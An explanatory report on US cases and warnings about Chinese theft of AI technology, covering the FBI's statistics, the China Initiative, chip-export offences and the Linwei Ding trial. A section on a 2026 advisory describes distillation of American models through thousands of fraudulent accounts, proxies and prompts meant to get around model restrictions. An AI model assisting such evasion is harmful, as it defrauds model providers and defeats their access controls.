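# FBI and Justice Department cases alleging Chinese theft of AI technology

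## The FBI's warnings about China and AI, and the crimes prosecutors can charge

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the US government's main investigative agency and domestic counterintelligence service. For years its leaders have accused China's government and Chinese companies of taking American technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), on a huge scale. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, has charged some defendants with stealing trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and others with shipping advanced AI chips to China without the licence that US law requires. The best-known theft case is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Most of the chip cases date from 2025 and 2026.

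The warnings are much broader than the cases, and the early ones had little to do with AI.

### What the FBI director said, and what he counted

Christopher Wray, who led the FBI from 2017 to January 2025, spoke regularly about Chinese theft. In a July 2020 speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he called it "one of the largest transfers of wealth in human history" (transcribed in Mead and Wray, *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party*, 2020). He said the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours, and that almost half of its nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases concerned China. By his count, more than a thousand investigations dealt with actual or attempted Chinese theft of technology, and economic espionage cases linked to China had risen by about 1,300 percent in a decade.

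Wray raised the subject again on 31 January 2022 at the Reagan Library in California. He said the FBI now had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal "our information or technology" and was opening a new one about twice a day, according to an FBI article that ccinfo.nl reposted.

These numbers measure the FBI's workload. The bureau opens an investigation on a suspicion, and the case may lead to charges, be closed without them, or go years without a result. The count also rises when the bureau assigns more agents to China, even if theft has not increased. The total includes both attempted and completed thefts.

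A new case every 10 hours is about 880 a year, and one every 12 hours is 730, so the pace fell by about a sixth between the two speeches. ClearanceJobs' *The Chinese Threat Is Real* (2022) described the drop as a mild improvement. At those rates, the FBI would have opened between 1,100 and 1,400 new cases in the nineteen months between the speeches. Yet the total stayed in the low two thousands, so agents must have closed roughly as many cases as they opened. Wray's headline figures don't include the more useful number, how many of the closed cases led to a charge.

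The description of the cases also changed. In 2020 about half of the China cases concerned stolen technology, but in 2022 Wray described all 2,000 as concerning stolen "information or technology". It seems more likely that the category had widened than that technology cases had doubled while the FBI was opening cases more slowly. The 1,300 percent increase is a fourteenfold rise, but Wray didn't give the starting number. If the rise ended at the roughly 1,000 technology investigations, it started at around seventy.

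The accusation may still be true. Wray also named three people whom courts had convicted, though none of their cases was about AI: Hongjin Tan, who stole trade secrets from an Oklahoma petroleum company; Shan Shi, who stole secrets about a foam used in submarines; and Hao Zhang, who took wireless technology from two US companies. Wray pointed out that once the government charges someone, it has to prove the allegation beyond a reasonable doubt.

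Wray raised AI only indirectly in the Hudson speech. He described the hacking of the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed data on 150 million Americans, and of the federal personnel office, which lost more than 21 million records. He said thefts like these fed China's development of AI tools. That claim concerns stolen personal data, which is different from alleging that China had stolen an American model or the designs behind it. BUILA's *FBI warns of Chinese gov't 'threat' in US* (2022) recounts that at the Reagan Library he pointed to "Made in China 2025", Beijing's industrial plan, whose priorities include robotics, vehicles and aerospace.

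At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, Wray said he was "deeply concerned" about China's AI programme. The New York Sun's *FBI Chief Sounds Alarm on Communist China's Artificial Intelligence Drive* (2023) quoted him as saying it was built on "massive troves of intellectual property and sensitive data" stolen over the years. In October 2023 he hosted his counterparts from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) at Stanford University, where they jointly accused China of stealing intellectual property.

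The FBI director's appearance before the House committee on China in January 2024 is often listed among his warnings about China and AI, though it was mainly about sabotage of infrastructure such as power grids. He told the members that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves inside American infrastructure "to wreak havoc", as Washington Examiner's *FBI director warns Chinese hackers determined to 'wreak havoc'* (2024) reported. At a security conference in Nashville in April 2024, he spoke again about theft in "the areas most critical to tomorrow's economy", according to an FBI article on file with the Ohio Legislature.

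In the Hudson speech, Wray said he meant the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and "certainly not" Chinese Americans. Critics of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's 2018–2022 programme against Chinese economic espionage and related offences, doubted that investigators had kept to that distinction.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the FBI made a far more specific accusation in a joint advisory with the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. An NSA notice lists the FBI as one of the issuing agencies.

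The subject was distillation, in which a developer trains an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and uses the questions and answers as training data. This doesn't require breaking into the stronger model's servers or copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

The agencies accused six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that the companies had used billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. To avoid detection, the companies allegedly spread requests over many accounts and used resellers and proxies.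 They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, as Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The agencies wrote that the activity went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded the next day by urging Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", though she said she had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry's spokesperson called the claims groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and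 threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li report this statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), also in Global Times, and add that the advisory contained no evidence. The advisory did give considerable detail about which company had used which models, but nobody has tested that detail in court.

The ministry had already made the same accusation against American companies in July, saying that many of them had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment, a US official told Reuters, in a report AsiaOne published as *China taps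 US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

China's defence that everyone uses distillation is right about the technique. The agencies themselves accept that it has legitimate uses, and Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites that testimony and locates the problem in how some Chinese developers got access. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had run more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which China's defence doesn't cover. The same figures also cast doubt on how much distillation matters, because DeepSeek, whose models are among China's strongest, accounted for only 150,000 of those exchanges, under one percent. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington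 sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several.

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over distillation by early December 2026, and whether one could is disputed. The same Reuters report on AsiaOne says the practice "is not illegal". Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, told The New York Times in June that its legality was "not clear", and the newspaper noted that courts had not settled the question, according to her firm Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

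Sokhansanj gives the best reason to doubt that distillation is trade-secret theft. A trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts, and prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, can draw out more than any normal customer would learn. A federal appeals court once let a trade-secret claim over mass scraping of insurance quotes go forward, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. Sokhansanj concludes that a claim over distillation would very probably fail under current law. He would think differently if distillers were obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, but he sees no evidence that they are.

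He finds the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, more promising. A 2021 Supreme Court decision means that breaking a website's terms of use is generally not a crime under the act, but using false identities to get back in after a company has cut off access might be. Even then, criminal prosecution often can't reach suspects who live in China, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

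### Four offences

Prosecutors have based their AI cases mainly on four older crimes. The maximum prison terms below apply to each count, and judges usually impose much shorter sentences.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission, meant it to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
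| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | 15 years |
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4819) | The defendant wilfully broke an export rule, for instance by sending a controlled chip to China without a licence | 20 years |
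| Smuggling goods out of the country (18 U.S.C. § 554) | The defendant knowingly exported goods against US law, or knowingly helped someone to do so | 10 years |

Trade secret theft and economic espionage both involve a trade secret. To qualify, information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. A design that a company leaves on an open server may not qualify. Both crimes also cover attempts and conspiracies.

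Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage differ in whom the defendant meant to help. Suppose an engineer at an American company copies a file describing how her employer spreads work across ten thousand graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips, made mainly by Nvidia, that train and run most AI models. She uploads the file to a private account, resigns, and joins a privately owned start-up in Shenzhen that has promised her shares. If she knew that this would hurt her old employer, she has committed theft of trade secrets. It is not economic espionage, because she meant to benefit herself and a private company. A company in China counts as a foreign instrumentality only if the government owns, controls or directs it to a substantial degree.

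If she had written to a state-owned research institute before copying the file and offered to build the same system there, prosecutors could charge economic espionage, even though the file and the upload would be the same. Their evidence for the extra element would come from her letters, job applications and business plans, because the file itself could not show it.

Many situations fall in between, such as a start-up with some money from a city government. Wray argued at the Hudson Institute that the line between state and private business in China is blurry or almost nonexistent, and that Chinese law lets the government demand information from any company. That may be a good reason for an American company to be careful, but a prosecutor must still prove what the particular engineer intended or knew. The "Chinese government awareness" of distillation that the agencies describe isn't enough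 either, because a government can know about something that nobody did for its benefit. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime, as Toren recounts in *AI Trade Secret Conviction Highlights Espionage Risks* (2026). In August the judge threw out the economic espionage convictions and left the theft convictions standing.

The two export offences don't require a trade secret or a theft. Export controls require a US government licence to send certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries. The typical chip smuggler buys servers through ordinary commercial channels, declares a permitted destination and then sends them on to China, a practice called diversion. The crime is sending the goods there without a licence and, usually, lying in the process.

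Prosecutors can often choose between the two export charges, or bring both, because smuggling covers any export that breaks another US law. In October 2026 they used the smuggling label for a California company owner who allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The export-control charge carries twice the maximum sentence of the smuggling charge, but it requires that the defendant acted "wilfully", which generally means he knew he was breaking the law. A shipper who honestly misread the rules therefore has a defence.

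The same act can be both theft and illegal export. Export controls cover some technical information as well as hardware, and emailing a controlled chip design abroad counts as exporting it. If the invented engineer's file had been on the control list, prosecutors could have charged her with sending it to Shenzhen without a licence as well as with theft.

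## The China Initiative of 2018–2022 and its critics

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, during the US-China trade war. In its fact sheet, the Department of Justice traces the programme to a US trade investigation that in March of that year judged a range of Chinese practices unreasonable. According to the USC US-China Institute's *Looking at the U.S. Justice Department's China Initiative* (2021), Sessions stressed one of the investigation's claims, that the Chinese state sponsored the hacking of American companies.

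The same day, the department announced an indictment that fitted this purpose well. VOA's *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018) reported trade-secret charges against Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, and UMC, a Taiwanese one. The alleged victim was Micron, an American memory-chip maker. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

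### From trade secrets to grant forms

John Demers, who headed the department's National Security Division, led the programme. At its launch, Sessions counted universities among China's targets, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese economic espionage is target of new Justice Department initiative*. One of the programme's stated goals was a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", meaning people who gather sensitive technology for a foreign government without being professional spies. The department was thinking of researchers in laboratories and universities.

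Trade-secret law is hard to apply to university research because most academics plan to publish their findings. Prosecutors focused instead on grant disclosures. Federal agencies ask grant applicants about their foreign jobs and funding, and a professor who deliberately omits a post at a Chinese university may have made a false statement. If the omission helped win the grant, prosecutors can also try to charge wire fraud. Neither charge requires proof that any technology went to China, and prosecutors charged none of the professors with economic espionage.

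China Initiative cases rarely involved AI. The main technology cases concerned memory chips, jet engines, turbines and the coatings inside drink cans. One of the cases closest to AI was against Haitao Xiang, a former Monsanto scientist who took a predictive algorithm that helped farmers decide how to treat their soil. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit economic espionage in January 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 29 months in prison.

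Two cases against Apple engineers were more directly about AI, since both men worked on the company's secret self-driving-car project. FBI agents arrested the first, Xiaolang Zhang, at San Jose airport in July 2018, four months before the initiative began. He had told Apple that he was moving back to China and planned to work for XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker. Apple's investigators found that he had downloaded many internal files shortly before resigning and had carried hardware out of a laboratory. Zhang pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and about $147,000 in restitution.

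Prosecutors charged the second engineer, Jizhong Chen, in January 2019, after a colleague saw him taking photographs in the project's workspace. They alleged that he had more than two thousand project files on a personal computer and had applied to a Chinese competitor. Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending in 2023. That year prosecutors unsealed charges against a third Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, who had flown to China in 2018 after agents searched his home. Prosecutors did not charge any of the three with economic espionage.

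### Three professors and a spy

The academic cases did the most damage to the programme's reputation. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was charged with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in January 2022 after concluding that they could not prove the case. NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback* quotes Chen describing the 371 days he spent facing charges as a "living hell".

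Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to go to trial under the initiative. Prosecutors said he had hidden a Chinese university post from NASA, which cannot legally fund joint work with Chinese institutions. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted that some of the information he had used against Hu was false. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu without a second trial, finding that prosecutors had not proved that he intended to deceive NASA.

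In April 2022, a jury convicted Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, all related to a position in China that he had not disclosed. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because the funding agencies had received the research they paid for. In 2024, an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction because the false statement could not have influenced any funding decision.

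Not every research case collapsed. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. But the programme's defenders have a stronger example in Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Working under cover, Xu recruited experts from Western aviation companies and tried to get the design of a GE jet-engine fan. American agents lured him to Belgium in 2018. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. A Tennessee jury also convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of economic espionage. She had stolen can-coating formulas and sought Chinese government backing for a factory.

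Politicians often forget these verdicts. In a House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2024* (2024), Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, wrongly said the initiative had produced no convictions related to economic espionage or trade secrets. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, wrongly said prosecutors had not charged anyone with spying. Lance Gooden, the Texas Republican who wants to revive the programme, said there had been eight convictions, far fewer than the best independent count.

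### What the numbers can show about bias

That count comes from the magazine MIT Technology Review, which published a database of the initiative's cases in December 2021. Its reporters drew on the department's announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. They had to build the list themselves because the department had never defined what counted as a China Initiative case. They found 77 cases and 148 defendants, of whom 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted, often on lesser charges.

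Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers both economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft, so the share with an economic espionage charge was smaller. Research-integrity cases, mostly about undisclosed ties, rose from none in 2018 to roughly half of the new cases in 2020.

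These figures are good evidence that the programme drifted from its purpose, but weaker evidence that it failed in court. Forty of the 148 defendants, or 27 percent, had been convicted, but Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021), quoting the magazine's findings, noted that 64 percent of the cases were still pending. Many of the accused hackers live in China and will probably never be tried in the United States. The 90 percent figure also does not prove ethnic bias, because a programme that pursues cases with a link to China will charge many people with Chinese backgrounds even if every prosecutor is fair.

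A fairer test is to examine all prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, whether or not they involve China. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2017), Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, drew a random sample of 136 such cases from 1997 to 2015 and sorted the 187 individual defendants by name. From 2009 on, 62 percent had Asian names and 52 percent had Chinese ones. About 22 percent of the Asian defendants were never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. Convicted defendants of Asian heritage also received sentences about twice as long as those with Western names.

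The first of these findings is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many people in each group steal secrets. Suppose 1,000 engineers with Chinese names and 1,000 with Western names handle valuable designs. If ten in the first group and five in the second steal something, and the FBI catches all of them, it will charge twice as many people with Chinese names. The court records would look the same if ten in each group stole but agents watched the first group more closely and missed half the thieves in the second.

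Kim's comparison of failed cases partly avoids this problem. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against the two groups should fail at similar rates, whatever the true rate of theft. A higher failure rate for one group suggests that prosecutors charged its members on weaker evidence. But a sound case could also fail because witnesses and documents in China are hard to obtain, and a dropped charge doesn't show that the defendant was innocent. The sentencing gap could come from bias, or from more valuable secrets and more serious charges.

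The economists Fang and Li found a similar pattern in *Red Scare?* (2021), which was inspired by Kim's work and looked for ethnic prejudice in prosecutions under the same act. *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were convicted on fewer, and their cases more often ended in dismissal or acquittal. Those found guilty were more likely to receive harsh sentences. The alleged victims' share prices also reacted much less when the defendants were of Chinese descent. Perhaps investors thought those thefts less harmful, though they may simply have expected less from a rival in China. I wouldn't put much weight on the share prices, but the higher rate of dismissals and acquittals is harder to explain without prejudice.

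James Mulvenon, a specialist on Chinese espionage, rejects Kim's approach. He argues in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US* that the relevant variable is nationality, not ethnicity. Names can't settle that dispute, since a Chinese citizen on a work visa and a third-generation Californian may share a surname. If Beijing mainly recruits its own citizens, an honest investigator will charge many of them, but that would not excuse weaker cases against Americans of Chinese descent.

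Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, extended the data to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. Just under half of the defendants were accused of stealing secrets for China's benefit. The Justice Department usually cites 80 percent, but that figure covers only economic espionage cases, which by definition involve a foreign state. For trade-secret cases, the department gives about 60 percent. Gorski and Toomey (2021), in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, point out that the study leaves out the many charges under other laws. The study therefore excludes the grant-fraud cases against professors.

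*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), a PNAS paper by the sociologist Yu Xie and four colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Over a third felt unwelcome in the United States and 72 percent felt unsafe, according to the SCCEI brief *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023). A second SCCEI brief reports that 61 percent had considered leaving and 45 percent were avoiding federal grant applications. It also reports that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who moved went to China.

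A survey of fear can't show whether prosecutors were biased, and worried scientists may have been more willing to answer this one. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) states that two of the researchers chaired a committee at the forum, which campaigns on the issue. Departures were rising before 2018, and the pandemic and better-funded Chinese laboratories probably account for some of the later increase. The fear still matters for a policy meant to protect American technology, because scientists who move to China can legally take their expertise with them.

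### Why the department dropped the name

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division under President Biden, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review of several months. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven any prosecution, and that genuine national security concerns had motivated the department's work. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for China-related cases and saw people with Chinese ties differently (The Washington Times, 2022).

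Olsen replaced the programme with a broader strategy against hostile states, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*, which Kwok (2022) wrote for clients of the law firm Skadden. His division would also supervise grant-fraud cases more closely and consider civil penalties instead of prosecution.

Gooden has cited Olsen's review as proof that the charge of racism was false. The review is some evidence for this, since Olsen had no reason to protect the previous administration. But the department was reviewing its own work, and the choice of whom to investigate can unfairly burden one group even if every prosecutor acts in good faith.

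Critics say the practices of the China Initiative continued after it ended in 2022. Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher said scrutiny of academics with links to China had risen sharply, though most of the investigations had not led to charges. His claim is hard to check because investigations without charges leave few public records. Arguments about selective prosecution and jurors of Chinese descent also came up in Linwei Ding's case.

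### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in Congress have tried to restore the programme by law. Gooden's first bill passed the House by 237 to 180 in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. In the debate he argued that Chinese Americans suffer most from Beijing's pressure and that the department had won only two convictions in the two years since the initiative ended. Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, replied that a newer task force on sensitive technology was already doing the job better.

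Gooden introduced a new version in February 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would set up a "CCP [Chinese Communist Party] Initiative" with its own resources and a six-year limit. It would revive the focus on non-traditional collectors in universities and require an annual report to Congress on topics including China's use of AI to steal trade secrets. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026, according to Legilist's *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act*, and sent it to the full House in June. It does not appear to have had a floor vote by early December.

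Supporters also tried to revive the programme through the annual spending bills. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a package whose accompanying report contained an instruction for the department to restore the programme's policies. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, defended the instruction as a necessary answer to Chinese technology theft. According to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, 82 groups backed a letter against it from the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus. Lawmakers removed the language before the final vote in January 2026.

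The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give the National Security Division about 3 percent more money, according to the committee's summary. But the bill would nearly double the 2026 budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on AI chips, to $450 million.

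## The case against Linwei Ding, 2022–2026

FBI agents arrested Linwei Ding on 6 March 2024, two years after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative. Ding, an engineer at a leading AI company, had copied its technical files and then pitched a start-up to investors in Beijing. The Wire China reported that Attorney General Merrick Garland and Wray spoke publicly about the case.

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in the company's data centres, so he was allowed to read much of what he later copied.

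### What he copied, and how

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), the chip Google designs for its own AI work: the chip's internal specifications, the machines that hold it and the software that manages it. Two concern GPUs, which Google buys from another company, so these categories cover the machines Google builds around the chips and the software that coordinates them. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication tasks from a server's main processor.

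The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the network or the scheduling is poor, expensive chips sit idle. Ding's files described how Google handles this networking and scheduling. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking an AI model or its weights.

Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that this method removed the authors' names and folder details that the company's monitoring software looks for.

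Published figures for the size of the theft differ widely but can mostly be reconciled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, and the 2025 version at more than 1,000. By the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The theft charges were based on only the 105 documents (about 8 percent) that prosecutors claimed contained trade secrets. These came to 2,425 pages (about 17 percent), which is why some reports say "2,000 pages."

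### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding accepted without telling Google.

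That August, Yuan asked Ding on WeChat whether material on Google's intranet was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was after a person left the job. His account of the law was roughly correct, which made it harder to argue later that he had misunderstood the rules about documents.

Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, helping Rongshu raise money. After ChatGPT appeared, he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They named the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing". In April 2023 they met three venture capital firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. He left Rongshu at the end of the month.

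In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that pays $300,000 for a 7 percent stake in each company it accepts. He presented Zhisuan as his own company, though he did not incorporate it until October. Prosecutors said he lied to get in by naming a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference. They alleged that he also set up a fake email account in the man's name and downloaded voice-changing software the day before a scheduled reference call.

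MiraclePlus accepted Ding. At its investor day in Beijing on 24 November 2023, he claimed on a slide that his team had developed Google's platform of tens of thousands of chips. The plan was to "replicate and upgrade it" for China.

Google's security staff noticed nothing until December, when Ding uploaded another 66 files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he was not looking for another job, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential Google material he held. Meanwhile, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office at his request. That month Ding also downloaded the earlier files from his cloud account to his own laptop.

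Ding resigned on 26 December. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Within days, an outsider told Google about the investor presentation. Google staff searched his network history and found the main uploads, nineteen months after he made the first one. The FBI searched his home the day before he was due to fly.

### From four charges to fourteen

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets, covering two generations of TPU, Google's GPU systems and its cluster-management software. In February 2025 prosecutors filed a superseding indictment with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

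The new indictment relied on three documents as evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. In a presentation dated 17 November 2023, Ding cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match international computing standards. A company memo dated 14 December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. But the espionage counts covered only 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023, so the earliest document was written seven months after the last alleged theft.

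Ding's lawyers asked the trial judge, Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco, to dismiss the case. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The remark was not a finding of selective prosecution, which generally requires a defendant to show that prosecutors spared similar people of another background. Chhabria also indicated that he would probably let the espionage charges stand.

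Chhabria allowed the espionage charges to proceed on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution* (2025). The defence had argued that "espionage" implied a foreign government's sponsorship, and that Ding had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria held that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. He also read "benefit" broadly, to include a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

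In the ruling, however, Chhabria warned prosecutors that they would have to prove an intended or known benefit to the Chinese government, and that a benefit to China as a country, or to Ding himself, would not be enough. He called the idea that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government "dubious". He let the charges go ahead mainly because of the memo about selling to public bodies. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he did not have to decide whether a memo from December 2023 could prove what Ding had wanted a year earlier.

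### The trial

The trial opened on 12 January 2026. The defence said the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Ding's lawyers said he had taken notes to remember his own work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Steve Novak, a defence expert witness, reviewed the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to rebuild Google's system or parts of it.

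Prosecutors argued that the documents explained how Google designs its chip systems and joins them into supercomputers. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors also had a sales pitch in which Ding claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build such a system.

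Novak's point is weaker than it sounds, because a document that isn't a complete blueprint might still save a competitor months of failed experiments. But Ding's boasts are also weak evidence of the documents' value, and much better evidence of why he wanted them. He was a mid-level engineer trying to impress investors, and Sinovation had turned him down partly because his pitch lacked technical detail.

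Prosecutors also came close to showing that Ding had disclosed Google's technology. MiraclePlus had asked applicants for a product video, and prosecutors said Ding sent one explaining technology that Google had built. Computer logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened the video in August 2023.

The jury did not hear Ding's FBI interview, in which he said he had taken the notes only for his career. A judge excluded the interview because agents had not read him his rights.

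Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets. After eleven days of trial, they deliberated for less than three hours, which is under two minutes per document. On 29 January they found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

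In February, Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial, partly on the grounds that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The Supreme Court has long barred lawyers from removing jurors because of their race. Chhabria rejected the claim in June, Law360 reported.

He upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He wrote that the government had "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The order of events was a problem for the espionage counts.

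| Period | What Ding did with Google's files | Whom he dealt with in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to early May 2023 | Uploaded 1,255 documents to his personal account | Rongshu and private investors |
| May to August 2023 | Sent MiraclePlus a video that allegedly showed Google's technology | MiraclePlus, a private investor |
| September to November 2023 | No copying that prosecutors charged | State-owned companies, a government-backed technology zone and a university, as well as MiraclePlus |
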